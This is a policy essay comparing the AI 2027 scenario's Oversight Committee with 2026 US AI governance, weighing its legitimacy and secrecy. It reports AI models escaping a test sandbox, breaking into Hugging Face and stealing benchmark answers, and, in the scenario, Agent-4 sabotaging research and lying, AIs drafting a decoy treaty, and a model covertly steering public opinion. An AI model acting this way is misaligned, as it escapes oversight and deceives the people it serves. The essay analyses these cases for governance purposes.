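Five days later, Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force because he wants to rename artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI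 Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Early reports differed about who would lead the task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and Ferguson both would. By December, Ferguson was one of three vice chairs, alongside Michael and Kupor.

All the task force members named so far are government officials. They meet AI companies as a separate party, whereas in the scenario officials and OpenBrain's leaders sit and vote on the same committee. The task force also has a much broader job than the committee. Trump asked it to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and talk to consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

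On December 3 the task force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

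Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relayed Semafor's view that the meeting gave the accord more weight. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have 93 days from signing the accord just to hire an auditor, which is longer than OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent.

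The auditors' independence matters more than the dates. Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its board evaluates the results. An outside auditor should be harder to mislead than the company's management, but no published provision gives the task force the right to send in its own testers. If an auditor found an AI like Agent-4 sabotaging research, the accord would leave the company to decide how to respond.

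### Control over releases

The administration has been much more forceful about which models the public may use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to prepare for classified tests and an access period of up to 30 days.

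The order said that it didn't authorize a mandatory licensing system. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls limit who may receive a technology abroad, but Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks.

On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for this instead of the open launch the company had planned. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew the consequences of refusing.

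The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were confidential. In September, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to release it. One reason they gave in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was that sharing rules only with the largest companies could give them an advantage over smaller ones.

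These controls give the White House power over a single model, and they are stronger than the committee's in one respect, because the government doesn't need any executive's vote. They are much weaker against the danger in AI 2027, because the access period comes before release. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, so it might comply with every rule about releases by not releasing the model.

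The Center for American Progress also worried that the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a new model and deny it to the Democrats. In the slowdown ending, the committee avoids such favoritism partly because a member might expose it. A system that the White House runs alone has no members from the other side who could expose favoritism.

The government has its own experts at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a request that raised concerns about their independence.

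A direct connection could help the White House learn of dangers sooner. It could also encourage experts to tell the President's staff what they want to hear. If every official on a real Oversight Committee received the center's findings through the same White House office, the center would be much less useful to the committee as an independent source.

### Who held models back

Both the government and the companies stopped or delayed AI models in 2026, but they acted at different stages.

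| When | Model | Who decided | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Access, for several weeks |
| June–July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Broad release, until officials approved it |
| By July | An unreleased OpenAI research model | OpenAI | Use inside the company |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release |
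| November | Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Start of main training, for at least six weeks |

The unreleased research model is the closest real case to Agent-4. That model and GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. They then used stolen passwords or keys and other exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said it had since deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

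OpenAI did on its own what the concerned researchers ask the committee to do. Its decision was easier because the break-in was plain evidence of a problem, while the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous. OpenAI could also continue its work with other models, whereas OpenBrain has no close substitute for Agent-4.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, the day before the accord. It had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Rugaber and colleagues report that Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model.

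Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of a model's development. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model until January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

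These cases are some evidence that AI companies sometimes hold back without being forced to. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do in OpenBrain's position, with a much stronger model, a foreign rival two months behind and no clear proof of danger. They also don't show whether an outsider could have overruled the company if it had decided to go ahead.

### The July letter and Amodei's proposal

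Many people at the companies want the government to be able to do more. On July 28, employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

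The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said many signers didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one. Experts told her that a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want someone neutral to verify that everyone follows the same rules.

Unlike the memo from OpenBrain's alignment team, the letter was public from the start, and executives and employees of rival companies signed it. Its request also concerns the whole industry, so a committee inside one company couldn't satisfy it, because the other companies would have no assurance that they could safely slow down too.

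In November Amodei proposed legislation that goes much further than the accord. The leading companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't support a general pause.

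The waiting period would apply to Agent-4, which OpenBrain wants to use to build Agent-5. Sixty days would be enough time for the tests that expose Agent-4 in the slowdown ending, but would use up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. A government that wanted to keep the lead would have strong reasons to shorten the wait or grant an exception, and the law would need to specify who could do so.

Amodei's plan depends on Congress, which is at an impasse over AI, while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Still, *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill that Rep. Trahan's office published, defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.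 The definition excludes deception during a test that the developer designed to provoke it. Agent-4's sabotage would fit this definition if someone could prove it.

### Which features have appeared

The table compares the October committee with the real arrangements and with Amodei's proposal.

| Feature | Oversight Committee | AI task force and accord | Testing framework | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
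| Trigger | Leaked memo and public anger | Hacking incidents and public worry | A model's hacking ability | Concern about the pace of AI |
| Members | OpenBrain's leaders and several officials | Officials, who meet company leaders | No joint body announced | Government, with evaluators inside companies |
| Number of companies | One, then six after the merger | Six | Developers of the most advanced models | All leading developers |
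| Binding force | Defense contract | None | Voluntary, but export controls are a threat | Federal law |
| Power over a single model | Can stop its use inside the company | None | Can delay its release in practice | Could block its training |
| Secrecy | Meets in private | Accord and deadlines are public | Unpublished | Would depend on the law |
| Role of Congress | Didn't create it, but subpoenas those involved | Didn't create it | Didn't create it, but senators have asked for details | Would have to pass it |

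AI 2027 was right that the White House would become closely involved with the leading AI companies without waiting for Congress. It was also right that the government would use existing powers in unexpected ways and keep important rules secret. The real White House has moved earlier than the fictional one in some respects. In the scenario's December 2026, the Pentagon is only beginning to hire OpenBrain, and no official has delayed a model.

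No official has yet received a vote inside an AI company, and the government hasn't publicly ordered a company to stop using a model for its own research. The scenario's committee doesn't appear until October 2027, so the prediction hasn't failed. The two real bodies closest to the committee have developed separately. The task force brings officials and company leaders together but can't stop a model. The other body consists of officials who can delay a release, and executives have no share in that decision.

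A joint committee would probably emerge only if the White House worried more about what companies do with unreleased models. Its strongest action in 2026 concerned hacking by people who might obtain a model. Export controls work poorly against the danger that a company's own AI is misleading it, because the company can keep the AI in the country and still use it to build a successor. A contract giving officials a say over internal use would fill this gap.

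One company would also have to pull well ahead. The Center for American Progress counts three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as having a clear lead. While several companies have similar models, a committee inside one of them would slow that company but not its rivals. The government would do better with rules for all of them. If one company had an AI doing a year's research every week, officials could reasonably decide that watching that company mattered more than treating all the companies equally.

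The President would then have to accept a real possibility of slowing AI development. Trump said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that there was no second place in the race with China. A committee under a President with these views might exist mainly to protect the American lead, and its officials would probably vote with OpenBrain's executives to keep using Agent-4.

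He would also need a reason to share the decision with the executives, most likely that they control information the government needs. Trump said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they were so complex. A government with capable evaluators inside each company could decide for itself and issue an order, but one that depends on a company's staff to explain the danger has more reason to put the company's leaders on a committee and is less able to tell when they are wrong.

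## Whom the committee represents and what could make it legitimate

The Oversight Committee has at most 20 voting members, and their decisions affect everyone alive. American voters elected one of them, the President. The others have seats because of their jobs in his administration or at a technology company.

### Who stands behind each seat

The President joins when the committee grows in November 2027. Voters elected him in 2024, when no such committee existed, so they never considered whether he should help control superintelligent AI. He isn't on the ballot in 2028, so voters can judge him only by voting for or against his Vice President.

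The other officials answer to the President. The Senate confirms the most senior ones, but only for their ordinary jobs, and the President can dismiss most of them. If they all follow him, as many as ten votes depend on a single presidential election.

The executives answer to boards of directors, which shareholders elect. Votes come with shares, so large investment funds have a lot of influence over executives, while workers without shares have none. Some founders answer mainly to themselves, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. The leaders of OpenBrain's five former rivals got their seats on the committee through their bargain with the President.

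Everyone else has to influence the committee from outside.

| Group without seats of its own | Influence in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|
| Congress | Subpoenas officials and executives, and funds payments to displaced workers, but doesn't control the AIs |
| Courts | Could hear a lawsuit, but nobody with a reason to sue does |
| Opposition party | Has a few sympathizers on the committee but chooses none of its members |
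| State governments | None that the story describes |
| Workers and the general public | Vote, protest and answer polls |
| Allied governments | Complain in public and hold summits |
| Rest of humanity | Almost none |

By February 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, governments in the Middle East, Africa and South America are watching uneasily as they become irrelevant to world affairs. A member of the committee could choose to look after people in those places, but those people could not force the member to do so.

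### Three grounds for legitimacy

A body is legitimate if the people it governs have good reason to accept its right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. A body can be lawful or popular without being legitimate. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, which he later used to judge the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from the people's part in choosing leaders and policies, while output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people.

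Another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly, fairly and accountably a body works. She argued that good results and strong participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, she argued, though bad procedure can discredit both.

The committee's best claim to input legitimacy is that voters made the President responsible for national defense and he is exercising that responsibility. This would justify a good deal if he made the decisions himself, but he shares them with executives whom no voter chose, under an arrangement that Congress never approved. Voters have also barely heard of the committee, so they can't be said to have agreed to it.

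The committee's procedures make its members more accountable to each other than to outsiders. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders be able to learn what a body has done, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Members can see in the shared logs what the others are doing with the AIs, and they can question and outvote each other. But no outside body regularly hears the committee's reasons or can punish it for a bad decision.

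Ordinary regulation can be much more accountable. Rost rates accountability as strong in the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, has advisory committees discuss devices in public, and can recall devices that turn out to be unsafe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also recommends keeping the people who estimate catastrophic risks separate from those who manage them, but the Oversight Committee both manages OpenBrain and judges whether OpenBrain's AIs are safe.

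The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind. By his test, people are free from domination only if they can challenge and overturn decisions that affect them. In 2028 the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI. The opposition benefits, but it depends on the committee's goodwill, much as the slave depends on his master's.

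The committee's strongest claim to legitimacy is its results. In the slowdown ending, the world avoids war, poverty ends even in developing countries, and medicine advances very quickly. But nobody could know these results until after the committee had taken power, so they can't have justified giving it that power in 2027. In the race ending, the committee has the same authority and procedures until the vote on Agent-4, and its choice leads to human extinction. The good results are therefore weak evidence that the committee was a good institution.

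Public approval is also less informative than it looks, because OpenBrain secretly instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve people's feelings about AI. The public has real reasons to be happier by the autumn, including the treaty with China, but nobody outside the project could tell how much of the approval came from those reasons and how much from the model.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) raises a deeper problem with relying on results when it asks who controls the people who control the AI. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, wrote the essay about two months before the scenario came out. It describes a possible future in which AI companies become partnerships with the government inside the security state. Elites have historically had a reason to share wealth and power because they needed other people as workers and soldiers, but they would lose that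 reason if AIs and robots did the work.

Carvalho presents this as a catastrophic possibility without claiming it is likely. It is still a serious objection to output legitimacy, because the committee's members would no longer need the public's labor. They might keep treating people well out of kindness or principle, as the story's committee mostly does. But a different committee could stop, and people who had lost their economic leverage would find it hard to resist.

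### How a chief executive and a President would each justify acting first

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project imagines how leaders who fantasize about taking over the world would justify this to themselves. A CEO would think that the President might order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so the company had to act first. The President would think that nobody had elected the CEO and that an unaccountable company shouldn't have such power. He would start with an executive order to restore democratic authority.

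The President and the chief executive both plan to work out a permanent arrangement later. The President is right that voters didn't choose the chief executive, and the chief executive is right that an elected leader could misuse an obedient army of AIs. But neither complaint shows that the person making it should hold power alone. The President's argument is more dangerous in practice because it is partly true and many officials would feel obliged to help him.

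Real AI developers have worried about this concentration of power for years. A footnote in AI 2027 quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against creating a structure in which one person could become a dictator if he chose to. The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

The committee addresses that danger by putting the executives and the President in one body with shared logs, which makes it harder for either to act first and gives both less reason to try. This is a good argument for having a committee, but it doesn't show that the committee represents the public, because the two sides can restrain each other and still agree to ignore everyone else.

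### The town halls of September 2028

The scenario's only public debate about the committee takes place during the presidential campaign. At town halls, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He gives no details, but hints that the people in charge are specialists in security and technology who know Safer-4 well. He doesn't mention that the President and several of his allies have votes.

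The Vice President's opponent demands more information and says Congress should control the AI instead of an "unelected committee". The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow while things are still moving so fast. This satisfies most of the public.

The Vice President has a point about emergencies. If an AI began to sabotage its own datacenter, nobody could wait for a vote in both houses. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, but even in 2008 it took 13 days to pass a bank rescue after the Treasury proposed one. By February 2028, Safer-3 makes AI research 200 times as fast as people could do it alone, and DeepCent's model makes it 150 times as fast. In 13 days, OpenBrain would do about seven years' worth of research and DeepCent more than five.

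Many of the committee's decisions allow far more time. The table uses the scenario's own dates.

| Decision | Time available | Part that Congress could play |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an AI that is sabotaging its work | Hours or days | Set the rule in advance |
| Keep using Agent-4 or stop | At most the two-month lead over DeepCent | Pass an emergency law, or let a few members take part |
| Replace both countries' AIs under a treaty | Several months to replace the chips | Debate and approve the treaty |
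| Give campaigns access to AI | Eight months, from March to the election | Pass an ordinary law |
| Decide whose interests the Spec serves | At least four months, from March to the July treaty | Debate it publicly and pass a law |
| Divide up resources in space | Probably years | Negotiate with other countries |

The Federal Reserve is a useful comparison. Its officials are unelected experts who can change interest rates or lend to banks within hours. But Congress created the Federal Reserve and told it to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, the Senate confirms its governors, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year. Elected politicians set the goals, and the experts decide how to reach them. The Vice President's reply supports giving experts a similar role with Safer-4, but not letting them choose the goals, as the committee does when it controls the Spec.

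His reply is also weaker in September than it would have been in February, because by September the United States and China have a treaty, the arms buildup has slowed, and both countries have begun to replace their chips. The opposition candidate could have asked why the emergency arrangement was still necessary.

Congress's 535 legislators can't supervise an AI day to day, but a small committee of them could. In 1946 Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five of the nine from each house could belong to the same party. The law required the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons to keep the committee fully informed. On a similar committee for AI, the opposition party would choose its own members, who could keep secrets and meet at short notice.

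### Who counts as "everyone"

In March 2028 the members discuss whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally. They ask Safer-3 to help them think about it, and soon have to consider who "everyone" is. It could mean all humans or only Americans. It could also mean a compromise between different views, with each committee member's view getting equal weight. They also aren't sure what balancing interests would mean. It could mean, for instance, giving every person the same amount or giving more to those who need it most.

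The members mostly avoid answering because they have more urgent things to think about. But the answer makes an enormous difference to people outside the United States, as an example with made-up votes shows. Suppose that 16 of 20 members want the Spec to serve only Americans, and four want it to serve all humans equally. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If each member's view gets equal weight, Americans' share of the total weight is

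0.8 + 0.2 × 0.04 ≈ 0.81.

The other 8 billion people share the remaining 0.19, so the Spec would give each American about 100 times as much weight as each foreigner. If one more member came to favor serving all humans, the rest of the world's share would rise by about five percentage points, without any foreigner having voted on the change. The compromise's results depend entirely on who the members are, even though it sounds fair because it treats them equally.

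Four months after the committee puts the question aside, a treaty that is very hard to change settles a large part of it in America's favor. In July, Safer-4 negotiates with DeepCent-2 over the resources of space and gets property rights to most of them. It tells DeepCent-2 that it will one day help its American masters fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. The two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce this deal.

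The Vice President could therefore reply that if decisions about values have deadlines too, Congress may indeed be too slow. But the committee had known since at least November 2027 that the Spec was vague about whom the AIs should obey, and Congress could have started then. The negotiators could also have left the division of space out of the treaty, or let a later agreement change it.

More such questions arise after 2028. The AI Futures Project lists several that society would have to settle, including what rights digital minds should have, whether people may copy their own minds, and whether they may use AI to convert their neighbors to an ideology. None of these has to be answered within days, and the answers depend much more on what people value than on technical knowledge, so experts on Safer-4 have no special claim to decide them.

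### What the critics have said

There is little published criticism of the committee's legitimacy. The most direct objection comes from a post on a little-known technology blog, *The AI Race We're Not Prepared to Lose Or Win* (2025). It uses the Oversight Committee as an example of handing unprecedented power to whoever builds the technology first, without serious democratic debate about the terms. This describes the October committee accurately, since nobody outside the White House and OpenBrain has a say in creating it. A forum post, *AI 202X*, quotes the committee's questions about who "everyone" is and warns of power grabs, but it is mainly about what the AIs themselves might want for humanity.

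Better-known critics have mostly objected to the scenario as a whole. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the good ending is utopia "from the US perspective", while the bad one is annihilation from any human's perspective. His passing remark wasn't about the committee, but it identifies a large gap in representation, because by 2030 the scenario has a world government with United Nations branding and obvious American control.

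*LessDoom*, a response published the day after the scenario, argues that most readers will take the slowdown ending as a policy recommendation despite the disclaimers, and complains that the scenario has no ending in which America slows down and China wins. A commenter replied that people are too quick to assume American control would be better, and gave about even odds that China would do more harm with a superintelligence. The post and the reply disagree about which country should have the power, but neither considers who within that country should use it.

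Another dispute concerns the government's competence. In *AGI probably not 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader said the scenario made the executive branch implausibly farsighted and flattered the President and Vice President. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had meant to show an incompetent government, captured and overwhelmed by corporate lobbyists and chief executives, and that this was largely true even in the slowdown ending. This reply addresses the charge of flattery but makes the committee look less legitimate, because the officials' seats give voters little voice if the executives have captured the officials.

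Kokotajlo has made some of the strongest criticisms. In a September 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that if researchers learn to give AIs chosen values, between one and 100 people might decide the values that reshape the world. He called this terrifying. The Oversight Committee, with 10 to 20 members, falls within that range. In the same interview, he described the slowdown ending as humanity getting quite lucky.

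He would prefer a process in which everyone gets a vote on the AIs' values. A few AIs might still run much of the world, but a huge population would have chosen what those AIs cared about. Rodriguez quotes two rules that such a vote might produce, one giving all humans certain rights and another giving them a share of the profits. He doesn't explain how billions of people would vote on a document as detailed as the Spec, or what would stop a majority from voting against a minority's interests.

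### OpenAI's blueprint and a reply to it

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for how the government should oversee the most capable AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, responded line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which reprints the proposal under its original title and considers what it would take to make each part work.

OpenAI writes that representative government should decide the pace of AI development, rather than any single lab, company or special interest group. It wants Congress to turn recent state laws into a national framework that replaces them. The Commerce Department's AI testing center would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and independent auditors would check the companies every year.

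The Oversight Committee meets one part of this standard and fails the rest. OpenAI objects to private companies "acting alone", and OpenBrain no longer acts alone once officials join its management. But the blueprint also calls for transparency, public accountability and independent oversight. In October, one company's leaders and several officials vote in a private meeting to decide the pace of AI development for the whole country, and perhaps the world.

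Khan argues that Congress needs its own ability to develop policy, because merely ratifying companies' proposals wouldn't be democratic. The committee's process wouldn't be democratic either if its officials only approved plans that OpenBrain's staff had written.

Her other main objections concern whether the blueprint would bind anyone:

- The testing center couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline.
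- OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although several of the obligations depend on the term.
- Nobody has an agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, and the center would work out its methods with the companies it tests.
- If Congress replaced the state laws before the federal system worked, neither would be protecting people in the meantime.

The Oversight Committee has more power than the testing center OpenAI proposed, because it can stop OpenBrain from using a model at all. Anthropic's proposal, which came eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A public agency with that power could be both effective and accountable.

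Khan also partly supports the Vice President. She notes that an agency must normally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons before it makes binding rules, a process that protects the public from rules that companies have quietly shaped but takes time. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents counted. A regulator that slow would be useless against Agent-4, so Congress would have to define the most urgent dangers in the law itself and give someone temporary power to act on them.

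### What would make the committee more legitimate

Congress could improve the committee's input legitimacy by passing a law that set its goals and ended it on a fixed date unless Congress voted to renew it. The law could also let the opposition's leaders choose some of the members. For accountability, the committee could publish the Spec and its members' votes, with a short delay for military secrets, and explain its decisions to a joint committee of Congress. Kokotajlo's later plan would go further and require AI developers to publish their research, partly so that people could see what values the AIs were learning. He worries that otherwise a few companies will choose those values in secret, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

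The public could also help write the Spec. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. A citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for hard moral questions, is slower. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge spent five weekends on the country's abortion law before making recommendations. A similar assembly that began in November 2027, when the committee first changed the Spec, could have reported in April 2028, three months before the treaty.

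All of these changes would mainly help Americans. Congress represents only them, and an assembly of randomly chosen Americans might well decide that "everyone" means Americans. A few members of an unelected committee who cared about all of humanity could give foreigners a better result than a fair American vote would, but foreigners would lose that protection if those members changed their minds or lost their seats. A treaty could protect them more reliably by guaranteeing every person certain rights and a share of the wealth, provided their own governments helped write it before the AIs did.

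## What the committee keeps secret, and from whom

In AI 2027, voters and foreign governments hear very little about the Oversight Committee's decisions, and they can't object to decisions they don't know about. In October 2027 the White House announces that the government has established oversight of OpenBrain, but the public learns almost nothing more about how that oversight works.

### What outsiders don't know

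The earliest secret is how capable OpenBrain's models are. In January 2027, about 250 employees and officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years, but America's allies don't. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deploying them, but the company counts only an external release as deployment. It can therefore use Agent-3 for its own research without telling the British government.

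The public more or less knows that the committee exists, but not how it works. AI 2027 doesn't mention anyone publishing the members' names, their votes or the rules they follow. The Vice President gives no details even at the town halls eleven months after the announcement.

OpenBrain also secretly instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve people's feelings about AI, as the AI Futures Project confirms in a footnote. This is worse than withholding a fact, because millions of people may ask a superhuman persuader what to think about AI without knowing about its instructions. The story doesn't reveal whether the committee approved them.

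The July 2028 treaty with China involves even more secrecy. The two countries' AIs write a decoy treaty for the public, which Americans celebrate, and a real one for themselves. DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, including that DeepCent-2 has betrayed its own country and would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of the resources in space.

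Inside the committee, by contrast, the shared logs let members see what their colleagues ask the AIs.

### What secrecy can protect

The risk of theft is the best reason for secrecy. China has already stolen Agent-2 by the time the committee exists, and the AI Futures Project believes no American AI project is on track to keep its models safe from foreign governments by 2027. Security experts at leading AI companies told Kokotajlo that China had probably already penetrated them and could take whatever it really wanted, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. Ideas are even harder to protect than models. Many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, so a careless paragraph in a safety report could save DeepCent weeks of work.

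Some capabilities are also dangerous to describe. In July 2027 an outside evaluator trains Agent-3-mini, a cheaper public version of Agent-3, on published biological data and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs through making a bioweapon. Safer-3 later produces a plan for creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, that would probably destroy the biosphere. Nobody should publish that plan, and even naming the idea might help a terrorist choose what to study.

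Military plans also need to be kept secret. By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the defenses they force on China are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40 percent. If the committee revealed the targets, DeepCent could fix the weaknesses being attacked. Diplomats likewise can't bargain well if the other side knows the least they would accept.

The secret treaty is the hardest secret to disclose, because if the White House told Americans about it, China's leaders would learn that DeepCent-2 had betrayed them, and the peace might collapse. But the President could still tell a few people outside the committee. American law already lets him limit notice of an especially sensitive covert operation to eight congressional leaders from both parties.

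Members may also speak more honestly in private. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret for about four months, which made it easier for them to change their minds. They then published the text, and state conventions voted on it. The Federal Reserve announces its interest rate decisions and the members' votes immediately, releases minutes three weeks later, and publishes transcripts after about five years. Both examples support private discussion followed by a public decision.

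| Reason for secrecy | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Model weights, training methods, datacenter security | Members, voting rules, the AIs' chain of command |
| Dangerous capabilities | Instructions and test details that would help an attacker | Overall test scores and the existence of a danger |
| Military plans | Targets, methods and timing | Who may order an attack |
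| Talks with China | Bargaining positions | In most cases, the terms after signing |
| Honest discussion | Who said what, for some years | The decision, the votes and the main reasons |

Publishing the members' names would add little risk of espionage, because most are company leaders and senior officials whom foreign spies already watch. Votes are more sensitive, because China could learn from a 6–4 result that two people could reverse American policy. That might justify delaying publication of the votes by a few weeks. None of these reasons justifies hiding the instructions in the public version of Safer-4, because disclosing them would reveal no weapon or military plan and would only make its persuasion less effective.

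### The case against developing AI in secret

Kokotajlo made the main argument against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected an AI company to hide its best systems because it feared a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown by the government. A few dozen people would check whether the AIs were safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials, much like the Oversight Committee, would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

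He thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that the people in charge believed was aligned. The White House would invite few outside experts because each one is another possible leak. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying only after bringing in several dozen outside researchers.

Kokotajlo estimated that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the AIs. The benefit could be large even if most of the added experts found nothing. If each expert independently had a 5 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one of ten experts would notice it about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and at least one of 100 would notice it more than 99 percent of the time. Real experts share training and assumptions, so the gain would be smaller. The experts would also need to test the model themselves.

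Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he feared that news of progress would make rivals race harder, and he hoped that responsible people would build the technology first. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race almost as hard anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expected China to find out. The Manhattan Project hid its work from most of Congress, but Stalin knew more about it than they did because Soviet spies kept him informed.

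His own scenario weakens the point about China. The United States catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027, two months before the committee exists, and by December neither country can easily hack the other. Secrecy about new methods would therefore work better in the committee's time than it did before. American competitors could also learn from OpenBrain's disclosures, at least until the merger in November. These are good reasons to withhold technical details, but they don't apply to procedures such as how the committee breaks a tie, which wouldn't help DeepCent build a better AI.

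Kokotajlo doesn't want companies to publish their models' weights. He proposed a compromise in which the public would know what the best systems can do and could criticize the people making the decisions. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model a company still used internally. The company would publish its safety case, and employees could criticize it publicly without getting their comments approved. He was less confident in these measures than in the argument behind them. A few of the 10,000 researchers could also collect a model's answers and use them to train a rival.

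Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, examined the same problem in a report that April on companies' internal use of AI. Its main concerns were that a company might lose control of a misaligned AI after putting it to work on AI research, and that a small group might use AI to gather power unnoticed. The race ending is about loss of control, and the slowdown ending is largely about concentration of power. The report doesn't show that either ending is likely, but it suggests that rules about public releases would miss both dangers.

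The AI Futures Project lists secrecy among the scenario's main takeaways. The public is already months behind the AI that companies have internally, and the same delay will hide much more once AIs automate research. The project concludes that a few company leaders and officials will make pivotal decisions with little oversight.

### Why so much depends on leaks

A leak leads to the committee's creation, and fear of another leak helps persuade its members to treat both parties fairly in the 2028 election. Nobody in the story has a regular duty to tell the public what is happening, so disclosure depends on individuals who are willing to risk their careers.

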